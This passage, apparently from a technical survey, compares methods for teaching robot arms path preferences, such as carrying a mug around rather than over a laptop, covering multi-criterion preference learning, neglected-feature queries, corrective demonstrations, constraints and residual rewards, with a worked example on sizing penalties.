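Destinations seem harder to teach with comparisons. In the same maze without the marked area, 15 comparisons closed 86 per cent of the gap between the ball's random performance and its performance with the true reward. The suggested explanation is that comparing trajectories is a poor way to teach a task when the destination matters more than the path. If so, a progress reward could teach the destination while comparisons teach the route.

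In the same work, a robot trained with a constant reward did about as well on many standard benchmarks as one trained with the true reward. With a reward of zero everywhere, the training method used in these tests gives every recorded action the same weight, so it copies the recordings. If every recording of the mug task went around the laptop, the robot would learn to go around it whatever the reward was. A test of a learned path preference therefore needs recordings of both routes.

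### Comparing attempts on named criteria

A single overall verdict can fail to show why a person prefers one attempt. In an example from Torne and colleagues, a robot has to put toast on a plate. In one attempt it uses its gripper's fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. With their method, Freeform Preference Learning (FPL), annotators pick a separate winner on each criterion. Annotators wrote their own criteria for the toast task, while the researchers mostly supplied the criteria for their other real-robot tasks.

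One reward model handles all the criteria. It is a version of Qwen 3.5, a vision-language model, with 4 billion parameters. It receives the name of a criterion, such as "carefulness", together with images from the whole attempt. At each sampled moment it produces a score g from the images up to that point, and the scores add up to a total for the attempt:

R(trajectory, criterion) = g(image 1, criterion) + g(images 1–2, criterion) + g(images 1–3, criterion) + …

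Training applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each criterion separately. The total adds up the scores themselves rather than changes in them, so a low score while the mug is above the laptop would not cancel out later.

Torne and colleagues also write each recorded attempt's scores into the instruction the policy receives, rescaled so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The policy, a fine-tuned version of the general-purpose π0.5, thus learns to imitate fast attempts when the instruction contains a high speed score and slow attempts when the score is low. When the robot is put to work, its instruction contains the scores people want. The researchers can then collect new attempts, have people compare them, and train again.

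The table shows success rates for all six tasks, except in the last row, which shows successes per unit of time.

| Task | Criteria included | FPL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a chosen bowl | Which bowl, speed, smoothness | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Fold shorts | Quality of each fold, wrinkles, speed, damage | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Put toast on a plate | Hygiene, plating, speed, damage to the toast | 0.70 | 0.30 |
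| Set a table | Placement of each item, formality, carefulness | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Put away two objects in order (simulated) | Order, placement, drops | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Put a nut on the right-hand peg (simulated) | Which peg, speed | 1.19 | 0.83 |

Across the four real tasks, with 20 trials per task for each method, FPL succeeded 75 per cent of the time on average. The next best method, copying the original demonstrations plus the robot's own successful attempts, averaged 37 per cent. The 38-point gain reported in the abstract comes from these four tasks, although it is attributed there to all six. The other methods tested on the real robot were copying the demonstrations alone, which averaged 31 per cent, and learning from single overall preferences, which averaged 33 per cent with as many pairs of videos as FPL and 34 per cent with more labels. In the first simulated task, FPL's lead over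 learning from overall preferences is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The baselines did not include a progress model trained on robot video. The closest was a method, tested only in simulation, that predicts how long the robot still needs to succeed, with a large penalty for failing. It conditions the policy on the change in this prediction between steps, which is a kind of progress reward. It succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts to put away the two objects. The recordings for that task contained few complete successes, so the result doesn't show how FPL would compare with a model like Robometer, which learned from far more recordings.

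The experiments show that a success signal can miss how a robot moves. At the table, robots trained on success learned to put the plates in the right places but often dropped them. Torne and colleagues don't list a region to avoid among their criteria for the real tasks, although an annotator could write "distance from the laptop" in the same way as "carefulness".

The nut task suggests that a robot can combine criteria that never appear together in its recordings. The recordings included fast and slow placements on the left peg, but only slow ones on the right. When instructed to use the right peg at high speed, the FPL policy took 253 time steps on average, compared with 334 to 406 for the other methods. Similarly, a robot that had seen quick trips over the laptop and slow trips around it might learn to go around it quickly.

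### Asking about what the demonstrations neglected

FPL relies on people to think of the right criteria. Merker and colleagues start from demonstrations and have the robot work out which concerns the demonstrator neglected. They sort the features in the robot's reward, such as distance to the laptop, into three groups:

- For a feature that the demonstrator handled carefully, the robot keeps the weight it learned from the demonstrations.
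- For a relevant feature that the demonstrator neglected, the robot discards what it learned and treats all weights as equally plausible.
- For an irrelevant feature, such as distance to an apple, the robot assumes a weight near zero. GPT-5.2 decides which features are irrelevant by voting ten times on each.

The second rule matters because a demonstrator who carelessly drifts close to the laptop can appear not to mind being near it. The usual method starts from that conclusion and has to use its first questions to correct it.

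The robot then picks the pair of trajectories whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. Most of that uncertainty concerns the neglected feature, so the two trajectories tend to differ in that feature. The robot can also tell the person what it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it.

In simulation, the quality of trajectories chosen using the learned reward was 13.0 per cent higher than with the usual method after five questions and 11.3 per cent higher after ten. The largest gain, 30.8 per cent, came after four questions in a scene with a stove, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether a sharp utensil pointed at them.

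Twelve people then answered questions about the coffee task. The neglected feature was the laptop in one half of the study and a person in the other. Correcting the robot's starting beliefs improved the learned reward, as did telling people what to focus on, and doing both worked best. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study doesn't show how well the robot can find them itself.

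Merker and colleagues also ran the best learned trajectories on a real arm carrying a knife in a kitchen with a stove and a cat. The reward was supposed to keep the knife away from both and the blade pointed away from the cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat or the stove, the knife still passed much closer to the neglected one after ten questions chosen by the usual method than after ten chosen by the new one. When the demonstrations had neglected the direction of the blade, even random questions were enough, because blade direction varied so much across the stored trajectories that many pairs revealed the preference.

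### Moving the arm along the preferred route

A person can also show the robot the path directly. Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues (2023), in *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning*, let people correct a planned trajectory by guiding the arm by hand. The reward has features for height above the table, closeness to an obstacle, which side of the obstacle the arm passes on, and speed. After each demonstration, the weights θ change as follows:

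new θ = old θ + α · [Φ(demonstration) − Φ(robot's plan)]

Here Φ is the total of each feature along the path and α is a learning rate. Suppose the closeness feature totals 10 on the robot's planned path over the laptop and 2 on the person's detour. With α = 0.05, a weight that started at 0 becomes 0.05 × (2 − 10) = −0.4, so the next plan loses reward for passing close to the laptop.

The closeness feature is e^(−βd²), where d is the distance to the centre of the obstacle, here the laptop, and β sets how quickly the feature falls as d grows. It is almost zero far from the laptop, so it avoids the problem that plain distance causes in SWIRL's cost functions.

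The robot adds its own objectives to the learned reward, with weights that the researchers set by hand. A penalty on path length pulls the arm towards the straight line from start to goal, much as a progress reward does, and another penalty discourages collisions. The robot plans the path before the speed. If it planned both at once, a reward for being in a certain region would encourage it to slow down there to collect more reward.

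Avaei and colleagues tested the method on 14 people, who taught a real arm to carry tomatoes past an obstacle. After guiding the arm for an average of 16.5 seconds in the first scenario, most were satisfied with the robot's paths for new start, goal and obstacle positions without correcting them. In a second experiment, everyone taught the same three preferences about side, distance and height. The robot's paths differed from people's own demonstrations by an average of 14 to 20 per cent of the distance from start to goal. Comparison paths that each ignored one preference differed by 23 to 39 per cent. The study didn't compare the method with another learning method, so it shows that people could teach these preferences quickly, but not that this is the best way to teach them.

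### Subgoals with limits attached

Demonstrations can provide both subgoals and path preferences. In *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Park, Noseworthy and colleagues divide a single demonstration into segments, each with a subgoal and, if needed, a set of constraints on how to reach it. Their algorithm samples different segmentations, subgoals and constraints, then chooses a combination that makes the demonstrated actions likely for someone trying to reach each subgoal within its constraints.

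A limit keeps a feature f close to its average f̂ in that stretch of the demonstration:

|f − f̂| ≤ ζ

The researchers choose the tolerance ζ, and the planner treats any move that would break a limit as impossible. Because the limits can differ between stretches, they can include a rule that applies only while the robot is carrying the mug. HIRL's reward would need a special feature for such a rule.

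Park and colleagues tested this by teaching a robot arm to move a clamp along a pipe without the two touching. They gave each method one simulated demonstration on a straight pipe, then ran it from 100 starting positions on each of four pipes. The ranges in the last row come from two settings that led to different numbers of subgoals.

| Method | Straight pipe | 90° bend | 180° bend | Several bends |
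|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward designed by hand | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning | 99 | 100 | 39 | 0 |
| Subgoals only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subgoals and limits | 100 | 100 | 97–98 | 95–98 |

The method with subgoals alone failed on every new pipe, whether it used 3 subgoals or 17. Extra subgoals described the straight pipe in more detail but didn't teach the robot to stay aligned with a curved one. A subgoal-based method can therefore include a rule about the path, and apply it in a new layout, if its model represents the rule separately from the subgoals.

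A limit on distance can still be too strict. If the mug stayed about 35 cm from the laptop in the demonstration and the tolerance is 5 cm, the robot must keep it between 30 and 40 cm away, so it may not move the mug further away. The 0-or-1 feature for being above the laptop works better, because the limit then only forbids carrying the mug over the laptop. With only one demonstration, the algorithm can also turn incidental habits into limits. To save computing time, it limits either all the features that stayed steady during a stretch or none of them. If the arm happened to hold the mug at a constant height, the algorithm could limit height along with the laptop feature.

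### Adding a correction to an existing reward

A team that already has a progress reward may not want to start again. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep the existing reward r⁰, which they call the *prior reward*, and learn a correction r′ from comparisons:

R(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰(s, a))

Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit the sum of the prior reward and the correction to people's choices, but updates only the correction. The correction lies between −1 and 1 at every step, and the method rescales the prior reward to a similar size.

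Another approach is to train a reward network on demonstrations and then continue training it on comparisons. In a simulated button-pressing task, this levelled off at 20 per cent success, while keeping the reward learned from demonstrations fixed and adding a correction reached 100 per cent. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to the abrupt change of training objective, which can damage what the network has already learned.

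The experiments used three kinds of prior reward: one written by hand, one written by GPT-5, and one learned from demonstrations. For the arm tasks, the handwritten reward is the negative distance from the gripper to the object and from the object to its goal, so it measures progress by distance. On eight simulated tasks, including opening a door and walking, all three versions learned faster than PEBBLE, the preference-learning method they build on. The main measures were success and total reward, so the results don't show how well a correction can teach a route. None of the prior rewards was a progress model trained on video.

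A prior reward can also penalise a detour. In the tasks that use camera images, the handwritten reward penalises the gripper for leaving a region of two rectangles, one between its starting position and the object and one between the object and the target. If a detour around a laptop left this region, the correction would have to outweigh that penalty to favour the detour.

### How large does the penalty have to be?

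On the mug's grid, the correction could be a penalty c for entering the laptop's square. The penalty has to be separate from the progress score so that the robot doesn't regain the lost reward when the mug leaves that square.

With plain progress differences discounted by 0.9, the route over the laptop returns 0.688 and the detour returns 0.537. The robot enters the laptop's square on its second step, so the penalty counts at 0.9 of its value. The detour is better if

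0.688 − 0.9c < 0.537

which means that c must be greater than about 0.167. This is slightly less than the reward for one step of progress.

The robot could do even better by leaving the straight line later. If it moves right to (1,0) before going up and around, it still takes six steps, but the loss comes on the second step instead of the first. This detour returns 0.577, so it is better than crossing when the penalty is above about 0.123.

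The penalty needed also depends on the discount and the layout. In the table, the robot takes the best alternative to crossing. In the table's fourth row, another object blocks (2,1), so the mug has to go two grid rows up. In the table's last row, the laptop and other objects block every way around, so the best alternative is to stop at (1,0).

| Situation | Return over the laptop, without penalty | Return of the best alternative | Penalty needed to prevent crossing |
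|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 0.800 | 0.800 | Anything above 0 |
| Discount of 0.99 | 0.788 | 0.774 | 0.014 |
| Discount of 0.9 | 0.688 | 0.577 | 0.123 |
| Discount of 0.9, longer detour | 0.688 | 0.455 | 0.259 |
| Discount of 0.9, no way around | 0.688 | 0.200 | 0.542 |

A penalty of 0.2 works in the first three rows but not in the fourth, where the robot would cross the laptop to avoid the longer detour. A penalty of 0.6 also works in the fourth row, but in the last row it makes the robot stop beside the laptop and never deliver the mug. The owner of an open laptop may want the robot to stop, but if the robot has mistaken a black notebook for a laptop, it has failed at a harmless task.

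A larger penalty can also make the robot keep an unnecessary distance. Suppose the arm accidentally strays over the laptop in one of every 20 steps it takes beside it. With a penalty of 10, each step beside the laptop reduces the reward by about 0.5 on average, while a whole delivery adds at most 0.8. The robot would get more reward by going a row further out, even though the owner might be happy with the shorter detour.

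How the designer applies the penalty also matters. If the laptop covers several squares and the robot receives a penalty for every step above it, moving faster reduces the total penalty, so a robot that crosses has a reason to hurry. A single penalty on entry removes that reason, but then the robot receives no extra penalty for staying above the laptop.

A hard limit doesn't require choosing a penalty size, and it suits cases where the owner would never accept the robot crossing it. It still needs a boundary, and a boundary that is too wide can have the same effect as a penalty that is too large.

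Comparisons alone don't determine the size of the penalty. Without discounting, both routes earn 0.8 in progress, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a person will choose the detour with probability σ(c), which is only 54 per cent for a penalty c of 0.167. If people choose the detour every time, a larger penalty always fits their answers better, and only a bound such as the one on Cao and colleagues' correction stops it from growing. Researchers would also have to ask about cases where people might accept a crossing, such as a brief pass over the edge of the laptop when the only alternative is a very long detour.

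### The cost of asking people

For the toast task, annotators compared 295 pairs of videos and made about 1,480 judgements under 41 different labels. Each judgement took a little over half as long as a single overall preference, because annotators made several after watching a pair once. But judging a pair on five criteria would take about 2.7 times as long as giving one overall preference.

Much of the evidence for learning from fewer labels comes from simulated people. In Cao and colleagues' experiment with a four-legged walker, a script that knew the true reward answered 1,000 comparisons. Real people are less consistent and get tired. Merker and colleagues compared the workload of answering questions with that of guiding an arm by hand, using a separate group of 12 people. On a scale from 0 to 100, physical demand was 3.8 for questions and 31.7 for guiding the arm. The difference in overall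 workload, 17.4 against 24.2, could be due to chance.

People also need to see the bad option. To learn that a mug shouldn't pass over a laptop, the robot needs an example of a mug doing so, and producing one on a real desk risks damaging the laptop. Merker and colleagues therefore showed their participants simulated trajectories. They didn't use a real arm with a safety filter because the filter would remove the unacceptable behaviour that people needed to reject.

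### Criteria that conflict

Keeping the criteria separate doesn't determine what the robot should do when it can't satisfy them all. FPL's instruction can specify both high speed and a wide distance from the laptop, but if no recorded attempt had both, the policy has little to imitate. Torne and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't solved how to choose the target scores. Averaging the criteria isn't an obvious solution. One of their baselines used the same kind of reward model but averaged its scores into a single weight for each attempt. It put away the two objects in 18 per cent of trials, compared with 84 per cent for FPL, although the baseline also trained the policy differently.

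Asking people to focus on one feature can make it harder to learn how they balance it against others. In Merker and colleagues' simulations with one neglected feature, questions that told people to focus on it improved the reward quickly, but the reward got worse after more questions. The answers showed people's preferences about that feature, not how to weigh it against the others. One participant in their study was also unsure how much to prioritise the named feature.

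Preferences can also conflict with the task. Avaei and colleagues found that a strong preference for staying close to an object could produce a path that briefly collides with it. Raising the collision penalty only partly solved this, because at some point the penalty began to override the person's preference.

### Moving to a new scene

Whether a learned preference carries over to another desk depends on which features the reward uses. In the maze, the learned reward depended on the ball's position and speed, so if someone moved the marked area, the ball would still avoid the area's old location. Avaei and colleagues and Park and colleagues use features such as distance to an obstacle or alignment with a pipe, so the learned preferences still apply when the object moves.

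These features require the robot to know the objects' positions and shapes. Park and colleagues gave their robot a geometric model of the pipe, and Avaei and colleagues considered one obstacle at a time. Even a correct position can be a poor summary of an object. In the kitchen test, distance to the stove meant distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the knife could pass near the stove's edge and still count as far away. A laptop with an open screen would have the same problem.

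FPL works from camera images and doesn't need a list of object positions. Torne and colleagues varied where the objects started in each real-world task, but collected demonstrations and comparisons for each task separately. Their experiments don't show whether a model that has learned "carefulness" from plates would recognise it when the robot carries a mug.
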